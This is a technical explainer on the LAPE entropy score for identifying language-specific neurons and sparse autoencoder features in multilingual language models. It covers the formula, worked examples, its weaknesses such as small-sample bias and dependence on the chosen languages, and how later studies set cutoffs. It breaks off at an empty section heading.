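# Entropy-based language-specificity scores for neurons and sparse autoencoder features

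## How the score is computed

Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, measures how evenly one small part of a language model is active across texts in different languages. A part that is active mostly on French text gets a low score, while one that is active about as often on French as on Chinese or Vietnamese gets a high score. Researchers use the score to separate parts specific to one language from parts shared by several. Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) for neurons, the smallest working parts of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler pieces. Both versions are still in use, for instance in *Multilingual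 Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The formula is short, and most of what can go wrong with it depends on what one counts as a unit and when one counts that unit as active.

### Neurons, gates and the meaning of "active"

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Each layer of the model updates these vectors in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward layer works on each token's vector by itself. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes out the original design. The layer multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

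$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

In the standard layout $W_1$ stretches a vector of $d$ numbers to one of $4d$ numbers, and $W_2$ brings it back to $d$. A neuron is one of the $4d$ numbers in the middle. To compute neuron $j$, the model takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, with the weights in column $j$ of $W_1$, and passes the sum through an activation function, here the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU. The result $a_j$ then multiplies row $j$ of $W_2$, and the output of the layer is the sum of all these rows:

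$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, W_2[j,:]$$

A neuron with $a_j = 0$ adds nothing to this sum, so with ReLU, zero is a natural threshold between active and inactive neurons.

Newer models have mostly replaced ReLU with smoother functions. The two common ones are GELU, which multiplies its input by the cumulative normal distribution at that point, and Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, $x\,\sigma(x)$. Both are positive exactly when the input is positive, but they dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, where ReLU outputs zero. This makes the distinction between active and inactive neurons slightly less clear.

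The larger change is the gated linear unit (GLU). A gated layer computes two numbers for each neuron from two separate matrices, puts only one of them through the activation function, and multiplies the pair:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1) \otimes xW_3\big)\,W_2$$

Here $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This version, with Swish on the gate, is called SwiGLU. Shazeer compared it with several related designs in models of equal size and computation. After 524,288 training steps, its log-perplexity on unseen text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 1.636, compared with 1.677 for plain ReLU. He offered no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

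A gated neuron's activation is the product of two factors, and Tang and colleagues test only the first. They count a neuron as active on a token if the output of the activation function, $\mathrm{Swish}(xW_1)_j$, exceeds zero, whatever the second factor is. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) uses the same rule and describes it as a simplification, which seems right. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the product can be strongly negative even when the gate is strongly positive, because the second factor can have either sign. The rule can therefore count the same neuron as active on one token where it adds its row of $W_2$ to the output and on another where it subtracts that row.

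They also found neurons for which treating Swish as ReLU is clearly wrong. For example, a gate input of $+0.1$ gives a Swish value of about 0.05, and the neuron counts as active. A gate input of $-1$ gives about $-0.27$, and the neuron counts as inactive, although with the same second factor its contribution to the layer's output is five times as large. The rule therefore records whether the gate is open but ignores the size and direction of the neuron's contribution. This gives a yes or no for every token, which is easy to count and compare across languages. Tang and colleagues also built a variant that averages activation values instead of counting tokens, but LAPE itself uses the count.

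The 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model with plain GELU layers, has about 492,000 neurons in 30 layers. Each layer has the expected four neurons per entry of the model's 4,096-number vectors. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 uses vectors of the same length but has fewer neurons, about 352,000 in 32 layers. Its layers are gated, and designers usually make gated layers narrower to offset the parameters added by the third matrix.

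### Why researchers also score sparse autoencoder features

Activation counts measure how often a neuron is active, but not what activates it. Suppose a neuron is active on French verb endings and also on dates in any language. Its share of active tokens will be highest for French and moderate elsewhere, and the label "French neuron" will describe only half of what it does. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic.

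The same work gives the best-known explanation, superposition. A vector with $d$ entries has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than $d$ properties of text, some of their directions must overlap, and one neuron takes part in several of them. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons also appear when the directions do not overlap but are not aligned with individual neurons. In both cases, the neuron is hard to label because it responds to several properties.

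A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find something better. It takes a vector $x$ from inside the language model, turns it into a much longer vector $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

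Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's vector space, called an SAE feature, and $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. Because $z$ has far more entries than $x$, each property of the text can in principle have its own entry.

"One feature, one meaning" is best read as the aim of an SAE, which features meet to varying degrees in practice. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model describe each feature from texts on which it was active, then predict from the description where else the feature would be active. SAE features scored better on average than neurons, though the advantage faded in later layers and was minimal in the last one. One feature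 was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it from the model worsened predictions of the letter "s" most. Two other features covered the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". Shi and colleagues treat this splitting of one property across several features as a documented failure of the method.

Early SAEs kept $z$ sparse by penalizing the sum of its entries, which also shrinks the entries that ought to be large. Two later designs avoid this. The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries for every token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) revived this idea from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). The JumpReLU SAE, proposed in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a separate threshold $\theta_j$ for each feature. It sets entries below their threshold to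 zero and leaves entries above it unchanged, so the number of active features varies from token to token, unlike in a TopK SAE. Andrylie and colleagues used TopK SAEs for their main model, Llama 3.2 1B, and JumpReLU SAEs for two Gemma 2 models.

The test "activation above zero" means different things for neurons and features. For a neuron, it means that the gate value is positive. For a JumpReLU feature, it means that the pre-activation exceeded a learned threshold. For a TopK feature, it means that the pre-activation was among the $k$ largest on that token, so the same positive value can count as active in one sentence and inactive in the next, depending on the values of the other features.

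SAE features also activate much less often than neurons. In the TopK SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used, 32 of 131,072 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 4,000. Some features are more frequent, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the features in an SAE of that width were active on more than a tenth of tokens. Neurons and features are also measured at different, though neighbouring, points in the model. Neurons are in the wide middle of the feed-forward layer, whereas these SAEs take the layer's output, after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together.

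### From counts to entropy

Tang and colleagues conjectured that some regions of a language model hold knowledge common to all languages, while others handle the vocabulary, grammar and idiom of particular languages. They compared the language-specific regions to Broca's and Wernicke's areas in the human brain, and developed LAPE to identify which neurons belong to which kind of region. Their baseline was a simpler existing method that selects every neuron active on more than 95% of the tokens in a language. A neuron that is active on nearly all tokens passes this test for every language, so finding neurons specific to one language requires comparing activity across languages. LAPE does this in four steps.

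The first step is to run text through the model, one language at a time. Tang and colleagues sampled 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for each language. They used seven languages for LLaMA-2 (English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese) and left out Japanese for BLOOM, whose training data contained none. They worked mainly with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, to limit other influences.

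Second, for each unit and each language $k$, compute the activation probability. For neuron $j$ this is

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{act}(xW_1)_j > 0\big)\;\big|\;\text{language } k\,\big]$$

where $\mathrm{act}$ is the activation function and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Behind the notation is a plain fraction, the number of tokens on which the neuron was active divided by the number of tokens in that language's text. For an SAE feature the condition becomes $z_j > 0$ and nothing else changes.

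Third, rescale. The activation probabilities of one unit do not add up to anything in particular, since a neuron can be active on 90% of tokens in every language or on 1% in every language. Dividing each by their total gives values that sum to one:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{m=1}^{l} p_m}$$

with $l$ the number of languages. These values have a concrete reading. Take equally long texts in all the languages, mark every token on which the unit was active, and draw one of the marked tokens at random. Then $p'_k$ is the chance that it comes from language $k$.

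The fourth step is to take the Shannon entropy of the rescaled values, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The entropy measures how uncertain one is about the language of the randomly drawn marked token before looking at it. If the unit is active in only one language, there is no uncertainty and the score is 0 (terms with $p'_k = 0$ count as zero). If all $l$ languages have equal shares, the score reaches its maximum, $\ln l$. This maximum is 1.946 for the seven languages of the LLaMA-2 experiments, 1.792 for the six of BLOOM, and 2.708 for the fifteen that Andrylie and colleagues studied, so raw scores from different studies are not on the same scale. A unit with equal shares in two languages and none elsewhere scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Tang and colleagues write "log" without giving a base, and Andrylie and colleagues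 write "ln". Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it does not affect the ranking of units.

A unit that is never active in any of the texts has no score, because the third step would divide by zero. This can happen with SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could permanently stop activating during training without measures to prevent it.

Consider a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens, 15% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages. These activation probabilities add up to 0.85. Dividing each one by 0.85 gives a probability distribution over the seven languages, and the score is the entropy of that distribution.

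| Language | Activation probability | Rescaled value | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0.246 |
| Spanish | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.306 |
| Five others, each | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.088 |
| Total, all seven | 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The score is about 0.99, roughly half of the maximum. That may look high for a neuron that most people would readily call French, but the five minor languages together contribute 0.44. If the neuron had never activated on them, and the French and Spanish figures were unchanged, the score would have been 0.50.

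### A score is not yet a label

The calculation does not determine whether a score of 0.99 makes a neuron French, or language-specific at all. Researchers can use the scores without such labels. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* examines broad trends in LAPE across a model without singling out the lowest-scoring neurons. Most researchers in this area do want labels, so they add an activity filter, an entropy cutoff and an assignment rule. They have to choose each of these separately, because the formula does not specify them.

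The activity filter is a minimum activation probability that a unit must reach in at least one language. It is needed because the rescaling step removes information about how often the unit is active overall. A neuron that is active on five French tokens out of 100 million, and on no others, gets a perfect score of 0. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its filter on the grounds that inactive neurons can trivially reach low entropy.

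The entropy cutoff determines which scores count as low. For neurons, it is usually a percentile, such as the lowest 1% in Tang and colleagues or a range from 1% to 5% in *Language Arithmetics* (2025). Whether a score of 0.99 counts as low therefore depends on the scores of the model's other neurons, so a neuron with that score could be selected in one model but not in another.

The assignment rule determines which language or languages a selected unit belongs to. Tang and colleagues assign a neuron to every language in which its activation probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The neuron in the example belongs only to French with a threshold of 0.5, but to both French and Spanish with a threshold of 0.1. Its score is 0.99 in both cases. Andrylie and colleagues instead compare the unit's activation probability in each language with its highest activation probability across languages. Tang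 and colleagues call a neuron language-specific even if it belongs to two languages, while Andrylie and colleagues use the term only for features assigned to exactly one.

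## What the entropy formula measures and what it misses

A unit that is equally active in $m$ languages and silent in all others has a LAPE of $\ln m$, so $e^{\mathrm{LAPE}}$ converts any score back into a number of languages. The mostly French neuron with a score of 0.99 comes out at 2.7, which means its activity is as spread out as that of a neuron shared equally by 2.7 languages. The formula measures only this spread. Researchers usually want to know whether the model uses a unit mainly for one language, and the following small examples show how the two can differ. The examples use invented activation probabilities, and the calculations do not come from any published study.

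### The overall rate cancels out

Rescaling removes a unit's overall rate because any common factor $c$ cancels:

$$\frac{c\,p_k}{\sum_m c\,p_m} = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}$$

The mostly French neuron is active on 60% of French tokens. A neuron that is active a thousandth as often in every language, and so on only 0.06% of French tokens, therefore has exactly the same score of 0.99. Removing the frequent neuron would affect most French tokens, but removing the rare one would affect almost none.

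In practice, the ranking favours units that are rarely active. A neuron that is active very often is usually also active in other languages at times, because of names, numbers or quotations, and this raises its entropy. A neuron active on a handful of French tokens and nothing else scores 0, so it ranks as more specific than a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages, which scores 0.75.

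The activity filter removes such accidental cases, but it also removes rare units that are useful and truly specific, such as an SAE feature for an uncommon French verb form. Very frequent tokens can also distort the score. Andrylie and colleagues found early-layer features that activate on function words and commas, and a comma feature's score partly reflects how often each language's texts use commas.

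A gentler repair puts the lost rate back into the score. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant by Zhang and colleagues that subtracts the unit's highest activation probability, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathrm{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

As before, a lower score means more specific. With $\lambda = 1$, the frequent French neuron drops from 0.99 to 0.39, while the rare one stays at 0.99. But the new term lowers the score for any activity, whether or not it is specific to a language. A neuron active on 95% of tokens in all seven languages has the maximum LAPE of 1.95, and with $\lambda = 1$ its new score is 1.00, about level with the rare French neuron. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7, this neuron ranks as more language-specific than the frequent French neuron. Zhang and colleagues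 use a separate $\lambda$ for each model, so this change replaces a fixed filter with a constant that needs tuning.

### Two languages can score lower than one

A neuron that is active on 30% of French tokens, 30% of Spanish tokens and no tokens in five other languages scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693. That is lower than the 0.99 of the mostly French neuron and the 0.75 of the neuron that is thirty times as active in French as in any other language. Any entropy cutoff that includes either of these French neurons therefore also includes the French-Spanish one. The score also does not depend on which two languages are involved, so a neuron with the same activation rates for French and Japanese would score the same, although a link between French and Spanish is much easier to explain.

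Tang and colleagues, who allow a neuron to be specific to two languages, found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each of these neurons is specific to about 1.5 languages on average. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which they suggest is probably because the two languages share characters.

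Andrylie and colleagues exclude such units. They assign a feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least half its highest across languages, so the French-Spanish neuron would get two labels and be excluded.

However, the rule compares each language only with the top one and ignores the others' combined activity. A unit active on 60% of French tokens and 29% of tokens in each of six other languages would be labeled as French only, because 29 is less than half of 60. Yet its LAPE is 1.90, close to the maximum of 1.95, and about three quarters of its activity is outside French. Requiring both a single label and low entropy would exclude it.

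Keeping only single-language units can also mislead researchers if models handle some related languages together. A researcher who discards every unit shared by Chinese and Japanese may be left with very few units for Chinese and wrongly conclude that little of the model is involved in processing it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping both single-language and shared neurons and labeling them separately. They call a neuron "language-related" if its activation probability exceeds a threshold in more than one language, so the boundary between the two groups depends on that threshold.

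### Adding or leaving out a language

A score also depends on which languages the researcher happened to include. Suppose that a unit has the score $H$ for some set of languages, and that a new language, once added, accounts for a share $q$ of the unit's rescaled activity. The new score is

$$H_{\text{new}} = (1-q)\,H + h(q), \qquad h(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The term $h(q)$ is the uncertainty about whether a randomly drawn active token comes from the new language. With probability $1-q$, the token comes from one of the old languages, and the old uncertainty $H$ remains.

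If a neuron is active on French and no other language in the test set, $H = 0$. If Catalan is added and the neuron is equally active on it, $q$ is one half for each language and the score rises to 0.693, even though the model hasn't changed. The neuron was never specific to French, but a test set without Catalan couldn't have shown this.

The opposite error is also possible. A neuron active on 1% of tokens in each of seven languages scores 1.95 and looks completely neutral. If it is also active on 63% of Thai tokens, adding Thai makes $q = 0.9$ and lowers the score to 0.52. Without Thai in the set, a researcher would have classified a strongly Thai neuron as shared.

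Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the presence of several languages, and that with a single language there is no feasible absolute threshold for deciding whether a neuron is related to it. This is because, with one language, the rescaled value of every active unit is 1, so every active unit scores 0.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object to LAPE on the same grounds. They computed it for two sets of languages: the seven used by Tang and colleagues, and English with nine Indian languages. Only the second set includes Hindi and Marathi, which share a script. A neuron equally active on these two languages and inactive on all others would have no score with the first set and a score of 0.693 with the second. If Marathi were dropped from the second set, the same neuron would score as perfectly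 specific to Hindi.

Their alternative, Activation Probability 90p, looks at one language at a time. It ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds the 90th percentile and takes the top $m$ for each language:

$$r^{k} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{I}\big(a > P_{90}(a)\big)\;\big|\;\text{language } k\,\big]$$

The paper's notation defines $P_{90}$ separately for each neuron and language. If this were applied literally, every neuron would exceed its threshold on a tenth of tokens in each language, so all neurons would get the same score. The percentile presumably comes from a wider pool of activations, as the phrase "overall activation distribution" suggests.

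This removes the dependence on the language set by giving up the comparison between languages. A neuron with high values in every language can therefore rank near the top of every list, a weakness shared by the 95% baseline of Tang and colleagues. The method also assigns the same number of neurons to every language by construction, so it cannot show whether a model has more neurons for one language than for another. Mondal and colleagues report that it selects largely different neurons from LAPE, so it is better to treat it as a measure of something else than as a corrected LAPE. They used both methods in their experiments on transfer between languages.

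A more modest safeguard is to recompute LAPE with some of the languages left out. This shows which labels depend on a single close relative being in the set, and it requires no new runs of the model because the activation probabilities for each language have already been measured. Adding related languages is more informative but requires running more text through the model. Even then, the label depends on which languages are included, so "active on French and on none of the other six" is more accurate than "French".

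### Strength and sign

LAPE also ignores how strongly a unit is active. For example, a neuron could be positive on 98% of tokens in each of the seven languages, with an average value of 3 on Japanese and 0.3 on the others. Its LAPE would be 1.95, the highest possible, even though its activation values clearly distinguish Japanese text from the rest.

The score also doesn't reflect differences among negative values. A neuron that is always negative has no activations and therefore no score, even if its values for English are far from its values for every other language. If a neuron is negative on all English tokens and positive on 90% of tokens in each of the other six languages, its score is $\ln 6$, or 1.79. Such a neuron distinguishes English from the other languages very well, but a search for low entropy would pick it among the last.

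*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows real examples of all these patterns. Its method compares the whole distribution of a neuron's values in one language with that in another, and between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it selects have a negative average value on English text. The method needs a 400-bin histogram for every neuron and language, whereas LAPE needs a single count.

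A zero threshold loses especially much information in gated models because most gate values are negative. For Llama 3.1, Mondal and colleagues report an average of about $-0.26$ and a 75th percentile slightly below zero in each of the five languages they list. (Their table evidently describes inputs to the activation function, since it includes values around $-0.8$, which Swish cannot output. Swish does not change their sign.) *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also reports that only about a quarter of gate values are positive. LAPE therefore ignores differences among roughly three quarters of gate values, counting them all as inactive.

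The variant by Tang and colleagues that averages activation values retains information about activation strength, but in their tests it separated languages less cleanly than LAPE did. Entropy also requires shares that are zero or positive, and the average value of a gate is often negative. Scoring those neurons requires an extra convention, such as shifting the values or setting negative averages to zero, and each convention gives different scores. A few very large values can also dominate an average.

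Mondal and colleagues moved the threshold to a percentile partly because negative activations might matter. Using the 90th percentile probably doesn't help much with this. In Llama 3.1, it lies between 0.14 and 0.17 for the five languages. If one threshold of that size applies to the whole model, the method still groups all negative values together, and now adds small positive values to that group.

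Another obvious idea is to apply LAPE to the full product in a gated layer instead of the gate alone. Here the formula breaks down almost completely. Let $g$ be the share of tokens on which the gate is positive, and suppose that the second factor is positive half of the time, independently of the gate. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so its activation probability is

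$$\tfrac12\, g + \tfrac12\,(1-g) = \tfrac12$$

for every value of $g$. A neuron whose gate is positive on 90% of French tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens would have an activation probability of one half in both, and its score would be at the maximum. Real neurons come close to this. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that activation rates at the gate differ by a factor of about three between the most and least active languages, but are close to one half in every language for the product. LAPE therefore needs the gate-only count, crude as it is.

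SAE activations are never negative, so sign is not an issue for SAE features, but activation strength still matters. Andrylie and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B that their selection method labels as Japanese but that activates strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words. A Turkish feature in layer 10 also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages. They point out that automatic descriptions of a feature rely on the examples with the strongest activations, which may come from a different language than the one in which the feature is most often active. The label and description of a feature like the Japanese one can therefore name different languages even when both are accurate.

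### Too few activations

So far we have treated the activation probabilities as exact. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited amount of text, which makes units that rarely activate look more language-specific than they are.

Suppose that the texts in all $l$ languages are equally long and that a unit is active on $n$ tokens in total, $c_k$ of them in language $k$. The estimated score is

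$$\hat H = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} \frac{c_k}{n}\ln\frac{c_k}{n}$$

An entropy estimate from $n$ activations cannot exceed $\ln n$, even if the unit responds equally to every language. The activations can fall in at most $n$ languages, and the entropy of a distribution over $m$ languages is at most $\ln m$. A unit with one activation therefore always scores 0, and a unit with two scores at most 0.693.

The estimate is also too low on average when $n$ is larger than the number of languages. The function $-x\ln x$ curves downward, so random errors in $x$ lower its average value. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives the proof. The approximate size of the error follows from the second derivative of the function, $-1/x$, and the variance of each estimated share, $p'_k(1-p'_k)/n$:

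$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] - H \;\approx\; -\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{l}\frac{1}{p'_k}\cdot\frac{p'_k(1-p'_k)}{n} \;=\; -\frac{l-1}{2n}$$

The standard repair, the Miller–Madow correction, adds this amount back. The usual version, given for example in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008), uses the number $m$ of categories, here languages, that have at least one observation:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2n}$$

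Consider an SAE feature that is active on 1 token in 100,000 in each of 15 languages. It has no language preference, so its true score is $\ln 15$, or 2.71. With 40,000 tokens per language, there are 600,000 tokens in total, and we expect about 6 activations. If there are exactly 6, the estimate is at most $\ln 6$, or 1.79. This requires all six to be in different languages, which happens less than a third of the time. More often, two of the six are in the same language and the estimate is 1.56.

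The table compares this feature with two that activate more often but just as evenly. The averages are calculated as if the number of activations were exactly the expected number.

| Active in each language on | Expected activations | Highest possible estimate | Average estimate | Average after Miller–Madow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100,000 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.91 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 60 | 2.71 | 2.58 | 2.70 |
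| 1 token in 1,000 | 600 | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.71 |

The correction works well with 60 activations, where it is hardly needed, but poorly with 6, because $m$ cannot exceed $n$ and the correction is therefore always smaller than one half. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimates the entropy of a language model's answers from five samples at a time, so the correction there is at most 0.4. For the rarest feature in the table, the correction raises the entropy estimate only from 1.79 to 2.21, even in the best case.

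The correction could use the true number of languages instead of $m$. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes that Miller's original correction used the known number of categories, and for LAPE this number is known. With 15 languages and 6 activations, this version of the correction adds 1.17 to every score. The average for the evenly active feature is now about right, but the best case becomes 2.96, which is above the maximum. A feature that is truly active only in French, with all 6 activations there, moves from the correct score of 0 to 1.17.

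Another option is to add a small artificial count to every language before computing the entropy. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that a poorly chosen count can make the estimate worse than no correction. Adding 1 to the count for each of the 15 languages would give the purely French feature a score of 2.40 and make it look widely shared.

More elaborate corrections exist, but they do not make up for missing data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared Miller–Madow with three of them on a related quantity, mutual information. With too few samples, Miller–Madow gave negative values, which are impossible for mutual information, and the other three failed without any such warning sign. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a theoretical result that the worst-case errors of the plain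 and Miller–Madow estimates never shrink to zero if the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of categories.

Using more text is the dependable way to reduce this bias. Bringing the rarest feature in the table to 600 activations would take 4 million tokens per language, a hundred times as many. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, enough for a neuron active on 1 token in 100,000 in each of seven languages to have about 7,000 activations. The bias is then about 0.0004, which is negligible for their neurons.

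Small samples are a real concern for SAE features. Andrylie and colleagues had between 40,000 and 120,000 tokens per language, and they report that 95% of their features' activation probabilities are below 0.0007. A feature with that probability would activate about 28 times in 40,000 tokens, and most features activate less often. Their own selection avoids this problem because their activity filter keeps only features that are active on thousands of tokens in at least one language. But the filter also excludes nearly all of the SAE's features, and anyone who lowers the threshold to study rarer features with the same amount of text will find many that look language-specific by chance.

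Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the calculation treats activations as independent draws, and tokens from the same document are not independent. A feature for a particular football club may be active thirty times in one French article and nowhere else in the sample, which is weaker evidence for a French feature than thirty activations in separate articles. Counting documents as well as tokens would help, but it would leave even fewer observations per feature. Andrylie and colleagues do something similar when they also require a feature to be active in nearly all example texts of a language.

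## How cutoffs are chosen for neurons

Tang and colleagues turn LAPE scores into labels with two settings: a percentile of activation probabilities and a share of neurons to keep. Later studies of neurons have mostly copied the first and sometimes loosened the second. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pool the activation probabilities of all neurons in all languages and find their 95th percentile, $t$. In LLaMA-2 70B, $t$ is 0.515.
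2. Discard every neuron whose activation probability does not exceed $t$ in at least one language.
3. Sort the remaining neurons by LAPE and keep those with the lowest scores, up to 1% of all neurons in the model.
4. Assign each of these neurons to every language in which its activation probability exceeds $t$.

Tang and colleagues mention steps 2 and 3 in the opposite order, but they probably applied the filter first. They call roughly 23,000 of LLaMA-2 70B's 2.29 million neurons language-specific, which is a full 1%. If they had taken the lowest-scoring 1% first, the filter would then have removed some of those neurons, leaving less than 1%, because rarely active neurons often have very low scores.

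### What the 95th percentile does

The value $t$ is both the activity filter and the assignment rule. For neuron $j$, the list of assigned languages is

$$L_j = \{\,k : p_{j,k} > t\,\}$$

and the filter requires only that this list is not empty. Every selected neuron therefore gets at least one language. If the assignment rule used a higher value than the filter, some selected neurons would belong to no language at all.

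Nothing in the rule limits the list to one language, so a neuron can get several labels. The entropy cutoff keeps the lists short, however, because a neuron that exceeds 0.515 in several languages cannot have a very uneven distribution. With this threshold, a neuron with two labels scores at least 0.64, and a neuron with three labels scores at least 1.04. (The minimum occurs when the neuron is active on every token of one language and barely exceeds the threshold in the others.)

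A single threshold also treats nearly equal activation rates differently and very different rates the same. A neuron active on 52% of French tokens and 51% of Spanish tokens gets only the French label, while one active on 95% of French tokens and 52% of Spanish tokens gets both.

Tang and colleagues explain the filter as a way to exclude neurons with negligible activation probability. That is a good reason to have a filter, but 0.515 is far above negligible. The filter discards a neuron active on 40% of French tokens and on nothing else, even though it has a perfect score of 0. It also discards the French-Spanish neuron from the earlier example, which is active on 30% of tokens in each language. The remaining neurons are all active on most tokens of at least one language, so a neuron for a particular French construction cannot be selected, however specific it is.

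The filter also affects what share of the eligible neurons "the lowest 1%" represents. With seven languages, each neuron has seven activation probabilities, and 5% of all these values lie above $t$. If every eligible neuron exceeded $t$ in all seven languages, 5% of the model's neurons would be eligible. If each exceeded it in only one, 35% would be. The 1% of the model's neurons that Tang and colleagues keep is therefore between a fifth and a thirty-fifth of the eligible neurons. With more languages, the maximum share of neurons that can be eligible rises, so the same two settings can be stricter or more lenient depending on the languages in the test set.

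### What later studies changed

In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) use both original cutoff values for 18 languages and six models. They reason that Tang and colleagues had already shown these values to be effective, but that evidence came from other models and at most seven languages.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, apply LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. They call the method "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". They keep the 95th percentile but replace the 1% cutoff with an equal number of neurons for each language. They set this number to the average per language under the original procedure, which is about 400 in both of their models. They do this because unequal numbers make languages harder to compare.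 If removing the Python neurons does more damage than removing the Ruby neurons, the reason may be that there are more Python neurons. As with the method of Mondal and colleagues, the counts can then no longer differ between languages.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai et al., 2025) keeps the percentile and the 1% cutoff but changes the score. The other two studies in the table with a percentage cutoff, *Language Arithmetics* and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, keep the score but select more neurons.

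| Study | Neurons selected | Reason given for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Lowest 1% | None |
| Rahmanisa and colleagues | Lowest 1% | Earlier success of the value |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Same number per language, about 400 by default | Easier comparison between languages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lowest 1% of an adjusted score | Follows Tang and colleagues |
| *Language Arithmetics* | Lowest 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% | To see how the share affects the results |
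| *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* | Lowest 5% | None |
| *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* | No cutoff | Interest in broad trends across all neurons |

All the studies in the table that assign labels use the 95th percentile, and none explains why it is better than, say, the 90th. *Language Arithmetics* gives the filter and the assignment threshold separate names, which would allow different values, but sets both to the 95th percentile. It says the two thresholds remove noisy or uninformative neurons.

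The share of neurons worth selecting can depend on what they will be used for. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* trains only the selected neurons on more text in the target language, so too strict a cutoff may leave too little to train. After training, average performance fell slightly for Georgian in Llama 3.1 8B, where Georgian had the fewest selected neurons of the twelve languages. The paper suggests that some languages might need a different percentage. That would make sense for training, but the number of neurons selected for each language would then partly reflect how much of the model the researchers wanted to train.

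### Three classes instead of two

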